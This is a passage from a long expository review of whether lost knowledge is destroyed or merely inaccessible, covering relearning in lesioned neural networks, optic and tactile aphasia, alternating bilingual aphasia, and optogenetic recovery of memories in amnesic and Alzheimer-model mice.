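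Hinton and Plaut found the same effect in 1987 when the damage came from new learning. Their network learned a set of associations, and later training on other material degraded them. Practice on just a few of the old associations improved the whole set. Each connection had a slow weight, which changed slowly and stored long-term knowledge, and a fast weight, which changed quickly and then faded. During practice, the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that the later learning had made to the slow ones.

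The items recover together because they share weights. Suppose a network has only three weights. Its answer to question A is the sum of weights 1 and 2, and its answer to question B is the sum of weights 2 and 3. Damage lowers weight 2 by 1, so both answers are 1 too low. Retraining on A alone raises weights 1 and 2 by 0.5 each, which corrects answer A and halves the error in answer B.

Retraining can also do harm. If the damage had lowered weight 1 instead, only A would have been wrong, and correcting it in the same way would have pushed B off by 0.5. But the gains outweigh the losses on average. If damage shifts every weight by an independent random amount of the same typical size, retraining A multiplies the expected squared error on B by

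1 − ρ²

where ρ measures how far the two questions use the same weights in the same way, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the squared error falls by a quarter on average. Small overlaps add up when there are many items. In a simple network of this kind with 1,000 weights, retraining 300 items with random input patterns would reduce the expected squared error on any other item by about 30%.

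By contrast, if a never-trained control network starts with zero weights and the right answers are arbitrary, learning A multiplies its expected squared error on B by 1 + ρ², because what it learns about A interferes with its answer to B. Recovery of B after retraining on A is therefore good evidence that the damaged weights still held information about B. The retraining itself supplied none, as in Deeb and Roger's test of a language model on held-out birth years.

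Few words are as independent of each other as random birth years. Someone who relearns that a lion is a big cat with claws may be able to work out some of the same facts about a tiger. If a patient's untreated words improve after therapy, some of the improvement could come from this kind of inference and some from practice with the test.

### Where recovery spreads, and where it does not

In 1996, Plaut returned to the Hinton and Shallice reading network to see how recovery depended on where the damage was. He lesioned the network, retrained it on some of the words, and tested it on the others. The location of the lesion considerably affected both how fast the network relearned and how much the untreated words improved. Retraining brought back many untreated words when the damage was near the units that represent meaning, but helped them much less when it was near the units that represent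 letters.

The structure of the task explains the difference. A correction among the meaning units that helps with "cat" often helps with "dog" too, because the two words share features. A correction between letters and meanings that helps with "cat" does little for "cot", because the two words look alike but have quite different meanings. Retraining can therefore give evidence about where the damage is, which the type of error does not.

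Plaut also found that practicing words whose meanings were unusual for their category helped the untreated words more than practicing typical ones did. Unusual words expose the network to more of the ways in which the category can vary.

The benefit can occur even without practice on the original material. In *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996), Inman Harvey and James Stone showed that when a network recalls one set of associations imperfectly, learning a new, unrelated set usually improves that recall. They explained this by the geometry of weight space, in which each point is one possible setting of all the weights.

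Three points along one direction in that space illustrate the idea: the setting at which the network knew the old associations, its present setting after partial forgetting, and a setting that would solve the new task. Training moves the network from its present setting towards the new solution, which also moves it towards the old setting unless the present one lies between the two. If each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle, the network initially moves towards the old setting two times out of three. It may later overshoot that setting, so the improvement may not last.

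In 2001, Stone, Nicola Hunkin and Angela Hornby tested whether people show a similar effect. Participants learned where the letters were on a keyboard with an unusual layout, and then had time to forget them. When they relearned some of the positions, they also became better at the positions they had not relearned, as would be expected from a network with shared weights. The result is harder to interpret than the simulations, because each relearned position also leaves fewer places where the other letters could be, so better guessing could in principle explain part of the gain. The participants were also healthy people who had forgotten something recently learned, and brain damage may leave less to recover.

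### One weight, many items

Hinton and Sejnowski's word network is hard to classify. Noise had altered the weights that stored its knowledge, so it had a storage deficit. But the two words left out of retraining also came back, so much of the information about them was still there. By that reasoning the network had an access deficit, because it could not use this information until training on the other words had corrected the weights.

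Both descriptions are correct because the same weight in such a network helps to store the meaning of "lion" and carries the activity that leads to the meaning of "tiger". Cutting it removes a little of the knowledge about lions and makes the meaning of "tiger" slightly harder to retrieve.

Shtyrov and colleagues simulated semantic dementia in a network that models 12 areas of the brain's left hemisphere. Each word in the network is a group of strongly connected cells spread over several areas. They either removed cells in the anterior temporal area (grey matter) or cut the connections into and out of it (white matter). Cutting a given proportion of connections did more harm than removing the same proportion of cells. This fits badly with the usual picture, in which losing cells destroys knowledge and cutting connections only isolates it, because the links between areas were themselves part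 of what the network had learned about each word.

Some versions of the distinction between access and storage deficits still hold in a distributed network. In Gotts and Plaut's theory, an experimenter can tell a depleted synapse from a severed connection by waiting, because only the synapse recovers, by itself and in seconds. Rogers and colleagues, who also keep control separate from storage, hold that enough damage to the hub makes knowledge unavailable, "not just hard to access". The condition that there be enough damage seems necessary because, with less, an item may fail every test and still be recoverable through practice on other items.

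What a patient has been doing since the injury therefore matters. Performance can change substantially in the first six months after brain damage, and relearning may account for some of that change. A patient who spends those months talking and reading gets constant practice on a subset of their old vocabulary, much as the retrained networks did. A word that still fails after such practice is more likely to be lost than one that failed in the first week. But practice also changes the surviving connections, so the pattern of errors at six months no longer directly reflects the original lesion.

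## Patients who fail through one sense or one language but not another

Testing a patient through another sense or language is a quicker way to find out whether knowledge survives than waiting months to see whether practice brings a word back. A patient who cannot say what a kettle is on seeing one, but can on hearing the word, still knows what a kettle is. The same reasoning applies to a patient who can answer in French but not in Arabic, and to a language model that can answer a question in one language but not in another.

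### What a second route adds

In the threshold model, a single score cannot show whether an item's stored strength or its link has weakened, but scores from two routes can set limits on each. Suppose a patient gets 60% of items right from speech and 95% from pictures. With a threshold of 3, the signals are about 3.25 from speech and 4.64 from pictures. A link can pass on at most the full stored strength, so that strength must be at least 4.64 of the original 6. The link from speech therefore passes on at most 70% of it.

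This calculation assumes that both routes lead to the same store. If the brain keeps one record of kettles for things seen and another for words heard, damage may affect only the record for words heard. The patient would still know something about kettles, but the failure with spoken words would be a storage deficit.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests are equally hard, but pictures often make a test easier. Shelton and Caramazza (1999), in *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing*, point out that a picture of a cat shows eyes, a mouth and four legs. A patient could work out from these features, but not from the word "cat", that the thing is an animal, has fur and moves by itself.

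Two patients with opposite patterns are better evidence than one, because if one route were simply easier, both patients should do better with it. Warrington described such a pair in 1975. One patient answered 78% of questions about meaning correctly from pictures and 58% from words. The other scored 63% from pictures and did better from words, though the paper prints that score as 75% and its published count works out at 67%. Pictures being easier for everyone cannot explain both results, but each patient could still have had a single store of knowledge, with a different route into it damaged.

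### Objects that patients can use but not name

Some patients have trouble naming things when they perceive them through one sense but not through others. Neuropsychologists call this optic aphasia when the sense is sight and tactile aphasia when it is touch. It differs from agnosia, a failure to recognise things, because the patients show some understanding of what they cannot name. A person with optic aphasia may be unable to name a comb they are looking at but still mime combing their hair.

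Shelton and Caramazza collected scores from four such patients:

| Patient | Naming by sight | Naming by touch | Other tests through the impaired sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.G. (tactile aphasia) | 96% | 63% | Handled unnamed objects appropriately |
| E.M. (optic aphasia) | 21% | 68% | Gestures 100%, judging similar uses 97% |
| J.B. (optic aphasia) | 45% | 75% | Miming 75%, detailed questions 62% |
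| D.H.Y. (optic aphasia) | 4% | 94% | Simple tests very good, detailed tests 50–88% |

On one reading, E.M.'s stores of visual and verbal knowledge were both intact, but the connection between them was broken. Seeing a comb gave E.M. access to the visual store, which was enough for the gesture, but naming it required the verbal store. Warrington, Shallice and others took cases like this as evidence that the brain has a separate system of meaning for each sense or type of input.

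The rival explanation requires only one store of meaning. M. Jane Riddoch and colleagues argued in 1988 that patients may be able to mime an object's use or pass multiple-choice tests with only part of its meaning, so success on these tests does not prove that sight reaches a complete store. If sight delivers only part of the meaning, a patient should do well on easy tests of seen objects and badly on tests that need detail. J.B. and D.H.Y. both showed this pattern. D.H.Y. had trouble sorting pictured animals by whether people eat them, and choosing the two most closely related items from a light switch, a light bulb and a traffic light. She performed normally when the same tests were given through other senses.

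D.H.Y.'s results weaken the case for two stores, because they suggest that visual knowledge had seemed intact only because the tests were too easy. But E.M. did not take the detailed tests, so it is unclear whether E.M.'s visual understanding was complete or partial. Whether or not there are two stores, D.H.Y.'s normal answers through other senses show that she still had the knowledge but had an access deficit from sight.

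### One store with damaged entrances, or several stores

The choice between the theories matters more when a patient keeps failing the same items through one sense or language, because the diagnosis then depends on the theory, as Rapp and Caramazza warned. If there are several stores, the patient may have lost those items from one of them. But if there is only one, success through another sense or language means that the items are still there, so the problem must be in gaining access to them.

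In 1990, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues proposed a one-store theory called the organized unitary content hypothesis. It makes two assumptions about how people understand pictures and objects. First, an object's appearance is a direct clue to its meaning, while the sound of its name is arbitrary. "Dog" and "log" sound alike but mean different things. Second, some pieces of knowledge are closely tied to others. A handle suggests gripping and a flat surface at knee height suggests sitting, so a patient might mime the use of an object without knowing everything about it.

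These assumptions explain the case of W.L.P., who correctly showed how to use every object but identified only 64% of the words for them, where guessing would give 50%. They also suggest why A.R., the patient with semantic access dyslexia, read more words after a spoken hint such as "Egypt" for "pyramid" (61%) than after a picture of the thing (45%). A picture of a pyramid may bring up much the same information as the printed word, while "Egypt" adds new information.

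Shelton and Caramazza also object that "visual" and "verbal" knowledge are hard to define. People learn what a fork is for largely by watching someone use one, yet theories of separate stores usually class an object's function as verbal knowledge. Someone who has only read about porcupines knows that they have long quills, which is a fact about appearance. A theory with separate stores has to explain how something learned by sight gets into the verbal store, and how something learned by reading gets into the visual one.

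The evidence for a single shared store includes the case of K.E., a patient who scored between 36% and 47% on a wide variety of tasks, whatever the form of the question or the answer. Most of K.E.'s errors were semantic substitutions, such as "lion" for a tiger. Damage to one shared store is the simplest explanation, although an injury could also damage two neighbouring stores to about the same degree. A 1996 brain-imaging study found that healthy people used overlapping areas when judging the meaning of words and pictures. The overlap fits a single store, but two neighbouring groups of cells could look like one area on a scan.

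Caramazza helped develop the one-store theory, so he and Shelton were not neutral reviewers. The theory can also explain opposite results, by attributing better performance with pictures to the information they contain and better performance with words to damaged visual access to the store.

In 1988, Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington reported a patient who could describe animals from pictures but not from their spoken names. The patient had far less trouble with the spoken names of inanimate things. A general fault in understanding speech should have affected both kinds of name, and a general loss of knowledge about animals should have affected the descriptions from pictures too. McCarthy and Warrington concluded that there were separate visual and verbal stores, each organised by category. In 1994 they used a further case to argue for a separate store of visual meaning.

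Someone who argues for a single store of knowledge could reply that the patient's knowledge of animals was slightly damaged and that the pictures supplied what was missing. One can test this by asking for facts that no picture shows, such as where an animal lives. If the patient gives such facts from a picture but not from the name, the patient must be retrieving them from memory rather than describing what is visible. That result would still be compatible with a single store in which only the links from animals' names had failed.

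The theory of controlled semantic cognition proposes both separate regions and a shared hub, so it draws on both the one-store and several-store views. On this theory, a patient could lose part of what one region holds and keep the rest, so the question of whether there is one store or several would have no simple answer.

### Consistency within a route and between routes

Comparing routes item by item can show more than comparing total scores. Warrington and Shallice tested J.B.R. and S.B.Y. on 40 items, both as drawings and as spoken names. They reasoned that a single damaged store should make the same items fail through both routes, while an unreliable link to the store should make failures through that route vary from one test to the next. If a patient consistently failed on some items as drawings and on different items as spoken names, that would therefore suggest two damaged stores.

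Their percentages and contingency coefficients again fit only one set of counts for each comparison:

| Comparison over 40 items | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R., pictures twice | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| J.B.R., pictures and names | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| S.B.Y., pictures twice | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| S.B.Y., names twice | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| S.B.Y., pictures and names, first session | 12 | 17 | 11 |
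| S.B.Y., pictures and names, second session | 16 | 9 | 15 |

J.B.R. fits the argument quite well. His results changed on only four items when he saw the pictures again, but on 12 between pictures and names. Although he failed to identify 13 drawings, he could define eight of those items from their spoken names, so those eight failures were not a total loss of knowledge. But nobody retested him with the names, so inconsistent answers to them may account for some of the 12 changes.

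S.B.Y.'s case hardly supports separate stores of knowledge for pictures and words. His results with pictures and with spoken names differed on 13 items on average, and his two sessions with spoken names alone also differed on 13. Switching between pictures and names therefore changed his results about as much as repeating the names did.

Even a perfect version of J.B.R.'s pattern could reflect either a damaged visual store or a single intact store that has lost its links to particular pictures. The disagreement is partly about words, since knowing that a certain shape belongs to a parrot is both a link to the concept and knowledge about parrots.

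### Spoken words in Wernicke's aphasia

Some patients have much more trouble understanding a spoken word than knowing about the thing it refers to. In word-meaning deafness, a person recognises a spoken word as a word but cannot retrieve its meaning, though they may still understand it in print. People with Wernicke's aphasia have a less pure form of this problem, because they usually also have difficulty processing the sounds of words.

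Thompson and colleagues gave three of their eight Wernicke's patients a 48-item test that used both written and spoken words. The three men chose 45, 40 and 47 correct pictures with written words, but only 21, 26 and 30 with spoken words. A test using only spoken words would therefore have made their loss of knowledge look much greater than it was.

The whole group differs from patients with semantic aphasia in the same way. In one task, patients heard a word and chose the matching picture from ten related ones. In another, they decided which of two items went with a third. The items were either pictures alone or words that patients could both hear and read. The averages below come from the individual scores.

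| Test | Wernicke's aphasia | Semantic aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken word to picture | 41% | 80% |
| Which items go together, pictures | 89% | 74% |
| Which items go together, words | 74% | 81% |

One man with Wernicke's aphasia matched only eight of 64 spoken words, barely above the six or so expected from guessing, but got 46 of 52 right when choosing which pictures went together. His picture score was still slightly below normal, as were most of the group's, so a faulty spoken route was probably not the only problem.

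In the repeated matching task, the two groups matched pictures to pictures equally well, but the Wernicke's patients did worse with spoken words. They also improved between the first and second cycles, while the semantic aphasia patients declined. The Wernicke's patients failed to respond most often in the first cycle. Hearing a word a second time may have helped them recognise it, before competition between related objects began to lower accuracy.

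In both groups, success with an item's picture predicted success with its name. This agreement could mean that both routes lead to the same store. But the patients pointed to the same kinds of related pictures in both versions of the task, so a confusing set of choices could have made an item hard in both.

### A language that comes and goes

For someone who speaks two languages, each language is a route to the same knowledge of things. Bilingual aphasia, which is aphasia in such a person, can affect the languages unequally. Michel Paradis distinguished six patterns of recovery, which Köpke and Prod’homme (2009), in *L’évaluation de l’aphasie chez le bilingue*, summarise:

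- Parallel: both languages return together and to the same degree.
- Differential: one returns better than the other.
- Successive: one returns only after the other has recovered as far as it will.
- Selective: one never returns.
- Antagonistic: the first language to return becomes unavailable again as the other replaces it.
- Mixed: the patient keeps blending the two.

In a few antagonistic cases, the language a patient can use alternates at intervals from 24 hours to several months. Parallel recovery is the most common pattern, accounting for about 60% of 132 cases published between 1990 and 1999. Paradis warned that these cases were not a representative sample. Researchers tend to publish reports on unusual patients, so unequal recovery may be rarer than the figure suggests.

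In 1982, Paradis, Marie-Claire Goldblum and R. Abidi reported two patients whose ability to use each of their languages alternated. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020) describe one of them in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*. A.D. was a 48-year-old nun fluent in French and Arabic. A moped accident in Morocco had bruised the left side of her brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. At first she could not speak at all, and then she spoke a few words of Arabic. After she was flown to a hospital in France, she could speak and name pictures in one language but not the other on one day, and the reverse was true the next day.

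A.D. understood both languages well throughout and could repeat words in both. Oddly, on a day when she could name pictures in French but not in Arabic, she could translate into Arabic but not into French.

Paradis explains in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain* why such a pattern cannot come from the destruction of one language's tissue. If the injury had destroyed the basis of A.D.'s Arabic on Monday, she could not have spoken Arabic on Tuesday. Healing or relearning might explain a single recovery, but not why a language keeps disappearing and returning. General tiredness cannot explain it either, because it should have made both languages worse on the same day.

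A.D.'s translations are further evidence, because on the same day she could produce words in the supposedly lost language when translating from her other language but not when naming pictures. Alternation is among the best behavioural evidence for an access deficit, but in A.D. it concerns the ability to produce words, and her comprehension suggests that she knew their meanings all along. Her case also doesn't show that every bilingual patient with a missing language still has it, since a language that never returns could be either inaccessible or lost.

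### How inhibition could block a language

In 1895 Albert Pitres proposed that a language could be temporarily or permanently inhibited instead of destroyed. Paradis later put a similar idea in terms of activation thresholds, which fall each time a word is used and rise with disuse. Speaking needs a lower threshold than understanding, because the incoming word helps the listener. This explains how A.D. could understand a language she could not speak. It does less to explain the daily alternation, since using French on Monday should have made it easier to use on Tuesday.

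David Green explains the alternation in terms of control. To name a picture in Arabic, a French–Arabic speaker has to suppress French names for it, which Green calls external suppression. To translate a French word into Arabic, the speaker has to avoid repeating the French word, which requires internal suppression within French. Each kind of suppression uses its own limited resource, which runs down with use and recovers with rest.

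On a day when A.D. could name only in French, she may have been unable to suppress French externally, which kept her from naming in Arabic. She could still translate from French into Arabic if her internal suppression of French worked. A day of speaking French would also use up her capacity to suppress Arabic externally while her capacity to suppress French externally recovered, so Arabic could take over the next day. To explain why she could not translate into French, we must also assume that she lacked enough internal suppression of Arabic.

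The account's flexibility is a weakness. It has four resources, two for each language, and each controls one of four tasks: naming in French, naming in Arabic, and translating in either direction. Some set of shortages could therefore explain any of the 16 possible combinations of success and failure on a given day. The claim that use depletes a resource is easier to test. If it is true, speaking only French for a few hours should make the switch to Arabic happen sooner.

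Sajid, Green and colleagues built a simulation that names, repeats and translates words for 12 concepts, such as "dog" and "hat", in English and French. They left its vocabulary intact but lowered its sensory precision, meaning its confidence about what caused its inputs. The damaged model reproduced both A.D.'s alternation between languages and the unusual translation. They connect sensory precision with acetylcholine, one of the chemicals in Gotts and Plaut's theory. The simulation shows that poor control could be enough to produce this pattern, but they built it to produce that pattern.

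Few other models are relevant to this question. *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia* (Chen, Cao and Cheng, 2026) reviewed 42 publications and found only one study that damaged a model to simulate problems with both language switching and translation.

Some people whose languages do not alternate also show signs of poor control. S.J., who spoke Friulian and Italian, could process clauses in both languages but kept switching into Friulian with people who knew only Italian. Group studies are less clear. Gray (2020), in *The Relationship between Language Control, Semantic Control and Nonverbal Control*, compared 12 bilingual people who had aphasia with 20 who did not. She expected related words to interfere more in the patients, but they interfered less. In earlier work, Gray and Swathi Kiran had suggested that patients may be so slow even on easy trials that the extra time they take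 on hard ones looks small.

*Brain dynamics of crosslinguistic interference resolution in Spanish–English bilinguals* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which people named pictures while ignoring a distracting word. They were less accurate when the distractor was a false cognate, a word that resembles one in the other language but has a different meaning. This drop in accuracy was not significantly larger in people with aphasia. A modest difference remains possible, but the result gives little reason to think that most bilingual aphasia occurs because people fail to suppress the other language.

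### Unequal scores after equal damage

Most patients with unequal languages do not alternate in which language they can use better, so a tester has to decide whether the injury affected one language more than the other. This is difficult mainly because people seldom know two languages equally well before the injury. *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia* (2025) warns that test results after a stroke reflect both earlier ability and the effects of the damage.

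The threshold model shows how misleading a gap between two languages can be. Suppose a person's Spanish words have a signal of 5 and their English words a signal of 4. With a threshold of 3, the person can name 98% of pictures in Spanish and 84% in English. A stroke then lowers both signals by 1.5, and the scores fall to 69% and 31%. The gap grows from 14 points to 38, even though the stroke damaged both languages equally.

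Age of learning is a second confound, because people often learn their best language first. In 1881 Théodule Ribot proposed that the earliest language recovers first and best, while Pitres argued that the language most familiar at the time of the injury does. Köpke and Prod'homme report that only 32 of 156 published cases fitted Ribot's rule, and in most of those the first language was also the dominant one. Pitres's rule fits more cases but leaves many unexplained.

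A later meta-analysis, *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?* (Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues, 2019), found that age of learning mattered more than proficiency and use, according to *Language Brain Representation in Bilinguals With Different Age of Appropriation and Proficiency*. A second language survived better if the patient had known it best or used it most, but mainly in people who had learned both languages early.

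Testing two languages at different times can also create a difference between them. Köpke and Prod'homme followed a 55-year-old German translator who had lived in France for about 30 years. He repeated 15 of 20 words in German but only 3 of 21 in French. The French test took place in March and the German one in May, while he was still recovering. His scores on most other tasks were similar in the two languages.

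A single word can be informative even when the overall scores are not. If a patient names a kettle in Spanish but not in English, the concept has survived the injury. Without evidence that the patient once knew the English word, the failure in English doesn't show whether the injury affected it.

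## Animal experiments that reactivate a memory after amnesia

Testing a patient in a second language or through another sense still relies on one of the patient's own routes to the memory, and an injury may have damaged that route too. In mice, experimenters can bypass these routes. They label the brain cells that are active while a mouse learns something, wait until the mouse no longer shows the memory, and then activate those cells directly, much as researchers can alter the activity inside a language model while it runs. If the learned behaviour returns, part of the memory has probably survived, but the stimulation may also have supplied something the brain had lost.

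Early in the twentieth century, the German scientist Richard Semon distinguished the engram, the lasting trace of a memory in the brain, from ecphory, the process by which a cue revives it. Every ordinary memory test depends on both. *Memory and Optogenetic Intervention* (2022) points out that optogenetics, the control of brain cells with light, lets experimenters act on the engram without ecphory.

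The method relies on engram cells, the neurons that are active during learning and needed for later recall. An active neuron switches on a gene called c-fos. In specially bred mice, that gene can also start the production of channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a cell fire under blue light. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the mice's food, blocks this production. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains that experimenters remove the doxycycline for the training, so that only cells active around that time make the protein.

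### Amnesia caused by a drug

In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT applied the method to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury or treatment. The researchers labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice received foot shocks in a distinctive box. Mice that remember the shocks freeze, or stand motionless, when put back in the box. Right after training, the researchers injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein production, and the others with salt water. New memories are vulnerable to such drugs only for a limited time, and anisomycin given a day after training caused no amnesia.

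Both groups had reacted equally to the shocks. Over the next three days they took these tests:

| Days after training | Place and light | Salt-water group | Anisomycin group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training box, no light | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different box, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 | Different box, light on | Froze | Froze about as much |
| 3 | Training box, no light | Froze | Froze less |

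The two groups did not differ significantly under the light, but with only ten mice in one and eight in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The last test shows that the stimulation had not cured the amnesia.

Light alone did not frighten the mice, since it had no effect before the labelling. It also caused no freezing in mice whose labelled cells came from a visit to the box without shocks. In a more informative control, the researchers disrupted learning by silencing CA1, an area further along the hippocampal pathway, while the mice received their shocks. Activating the labelled dentate cells later produced no recall. Labelled cells and a history of shocks were therefore not enough, and the light seems to have worked only if the brain had encoded the experience.

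The researchers also measured how the drug, anisomycin, had changed the engram cells. In the salt-water group, engram cells responded more strongly than neighbouring cells to signals from the entorhinal cortex, which passes information to the hippocampus. The engram cells also had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where a neuron receives many of its inputs. The anisomycin group showed neither difference. But in both groups, dentate engram cells were more likely to connect to engram cells in CA3, the next area in the pathway, than to other CA3 cells.

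Tonegawa's laboratory proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help natural cues reactivate it. If so, the drug caused an access deficit. Tonegawa told MIT News that the conclusion was provocative because the dogma had been that synaptic strength stores a memory.

### Did the light find the memory or supply part of it?

The label complicates this diagnosis. It is an artificial record of which cells were active around the time of training, and anisomycin did not reduce it. When a mouse returns to the training box, the sight and smell of the box have to activate those cells, whereas the light activates them through the label. If the brain has lost the information about which cells belong to the box, the label supplies it. The connection from those cells to fear, however, must come from the mouse's own brain.

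Whether the missing part counts as memory depends on one's theory of storage, as Rapp and Caramazza argued about the patients. If knowing that a box is dangerous includes the path from the box's appearance to the engram cells, weakened synapses on that path are a partial storage deficit. Tonegawa's laboratory treats those synapses as part of retrieval.

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, tried to settle the matter with further experiments in the same laboratory. Light could still produce recall eight days after training. They also used a toxin to stop labelled cells from passing on signals. Blocking the connections into the dentate engram cells left recall by light intact, but blocking their connections to CA3 abolished it, in both healthy and amnesic mice. Roy and colleagues took this as causal evidence that the connections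 are the basis of the memory, but the evidence is weaker than that, because a signal from the dentate cells has to leave through their outputs whether or not those outputs store anything. Healthy mice with the same blockage also recalled the box normally from natural cues.

Another of their results suggests that the drug had damaged more than access to the memory. At a quarter of full laser power, the light made healthy mice freeze but not amnesic ones, although it activated the labelled dentate cells equally well in both. In the amnesic mice, fewer engram cells then responded in CA3 and the amygdala, a region central to fear. At half power and above, the two groups froze equally.

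Equal freezing does not prove equal memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cells further along need a signal of at least 3 to trigger freezing, and that the drug has weakened their connections with the dentate cells from 1 to 0.6. If weak light makes the dentate cells send a signal of 4, it arrives as 4 in a healthy mouse but 2.4 in an amnesic one, so only the healthy mouse freezes. If strong light makes them send 8, the signals arrive as 8 and 4.8, and both mice freeze. The strong light has compensated for a 40% loss of strength in the connections that supposedly store the memory.

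The best evidence that the memory survived comes from an experiment that restored recall without light. Roy and colleagues injected anisomycin into CA1 only, and made the labelled cells there produce an active form of PAK1, a protein that helps spines to grow. Five days after training, the cells had a normal spine density. The mice froze more than untreated amnesic mice did in the training box, but not in a neutral box. PAK1 carries no information about boxes, so the ability to tell them apart must have come from the mice's own brains. This resembles the recovery of untrained words in Hinton and Sejnowski's network, where the retraining gave no information about the missing words. But the label still determined which cells grew new spines, and the rest of the hippocampus, which had not received the drug, could have kept the distinction between the boxes.

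### Mouse models of Alzheimer's disease

Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's*, found a similar pattern in mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease. The seven-month-old mice had no amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. They remembered a shock after an hour but not after a day. Shining light on the labelled dentate cells made the mice freeze as much as healthy mice, but repeated sessions did not restore recall from natural cues.

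Recall from natural cues improved when the researchers strengthened the synapses that bring signals to the engram cells. They did this by aiming rapid pulses of light at fibres from entorhinal cells that had been active during training. In a test in the training box, untreated mice froze about 20% of the time and healthy mice about 49%. The treatment increased freezing and returned spine density to normal. Killing the labelled dentate cells reduced the freezing again, so the recovery depended at least partly on them. Stimulating a much wider set of entorhinal fibres did not help.

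Roy and colleagues concluded that the mice had a retrieval impairment, though they accepted that storage might fail later in the disease. By nine months the mice failed the memory test even an hour after training, which suggests that they were no longer encoding the experience properly. In a comment on Roy and colleagues, a researcher at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan objected that the mice are not models of early Alzheimer's disease, because neurodegeneration has already begun by the time people reach that stage. This is a serious objection to applying the result to patients, because stored memories could be lost when neurons die. The experiments also concern memories of events, and Roy and colleagues limit their conclusion to these, so the results do little to explain why a patient no longer knows what an elephant is.

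Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025) used a drug instead of light to excite neurons that had been active during learning, after giving those neurons a receptor for the drug. In *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, they report that this rescued memory in another mouse model of Alzheimer's disease. Some of the tasks did not require the mice to learn an association, so the result does not rest on learned fear alone. But according to the review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, stimulation can also change the excitability of unlabelled neurons nearby, so the engram cells may not be responsible for all of the improvement in such experiments.

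### Memories from infancy

Healthy animals forget too, and young ones forget especially fast. Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, trained mice at 17 days old. A day later, these mice froze as much as mice trained as adults. At 30 and 90 days they hardly froze, while the adults' memory lasted. Shining light on the labelled dentate cells restored freezing 15, 30 and 90 days after training.

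Three controls show that the effect depended on particular cells. Light had no effect on mice that had received the same training without a label. It also had no effect when the labelled cells were those active in the home cage or during a visit to a different, neutral place.

The recovery was only partial. Mice trained in infancy froze for 14–24% of the time under the light, while those trained as adults froze for 61–72% of the time when simply returned to the box. The light reactivated about three-quarters or more of the labelled dentate cells, so a failure to reach those cells is unlikely to explain the difference. Guskjolen and colleagues suggest that the light made the cells fire in an unnaturally synchronised pattern, that infant memories never became properly established in the cortex, or that parts of the memory trace had decayed. They conclude that infant forgetting probably involves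 both storage and retrieval failure.

That conclusion is sensible, but the gap of nearly 50 percentage points does not measure how much the mice had lost, because it compares stimulation in one group with natural recall in the other. *Engram neurons*, a review, reports that artificial reactivation generally produces only partial recall, though recall is stronger when experimenters activate several brain regions at once. Adults given the same light stimulation would have been a fairer comparison.

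A failed attempt at stimulation is even harder to interpret. In Tonegawa's laboratory, stimulating cells in CA1 with 20 light pulses a second failed to produce recall, but four pulses a second worked. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* therefore recommends testing several frequencies before deciding that a region holds no engram. Guskjolen and colleagues cite an earlier study of infant rats in which a drug restored a fear memory after 10 days but not after 60. Light recovered a similar memory in mice after 90 days, so the drug's failure may not mean that the rats' memory was gone.

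### What freezing does not reveal

*Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* raises the more basic objection that reactivating the neurons that were active during a behaviour will, unsurprisingly, make an animal behave similarly. Mice also freeze during training, so the light might simply reproduce that freezing. Comparing them with mice that visited the box without shocks doesn't rule this out, because those mice had no reason to freeze while their cells were being labelled.

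*Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports an experiment that labelled cells during much shorter periods of the training session. Mice later froze when the researchers activated cells that had been active during the shock or during freezing, but not when they activated cells that had been active before the shock or while the mouse was not freezing. This fits the idea of a replay, but a memory of the shock would also explain it. Either way, the freezing may reflect the shock more than what the mouse knows about the box.

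Other behaviour fits the replay explanation less well. In the 2015 study, mice with drug-induced amnesia also avoided the part of a box where the light came on, which requires them to move. In the Alzheimer's study, strengthening the synapses also improved memory for where an object had been, a test that involves no fear.

The 2015 study also tested whether the surviving memory was specific to one place. The researchers labelled cells while mice explored box A without shocks, then gave some of the mice anisomycin. Later they shocked the mice while using light to activate the labelled cells. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes this procedure as a way to form a false memory. These mice afterwards froze in box A but not in box B, whether or not they had received the drug. Mice shocked without the light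 froze in neither box.

The labelled cells therefore still represented box A well enough to distinguish it from box B. A simple replay of freezing cannot explain this, because the mice had not yet been shocked when the cells were labelled. Before the shocks, box A had reactivated fewer of the labelled cells in the drugged mice than in the others, but afterwards box A itself triggered the fear. Pairing the light with the shocks may have strengthened the path to those cells, in which case the test helped create the access it measured.

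A mouse can also tell two boxes apart without a very detailed memory. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises studies reporting that the growth of new neurons gradually makes dentate engrams less specific, so that precise memories become more general. A mouse that remembered only that some box was dangerous could freeze under the light as much as one that remembered which box.

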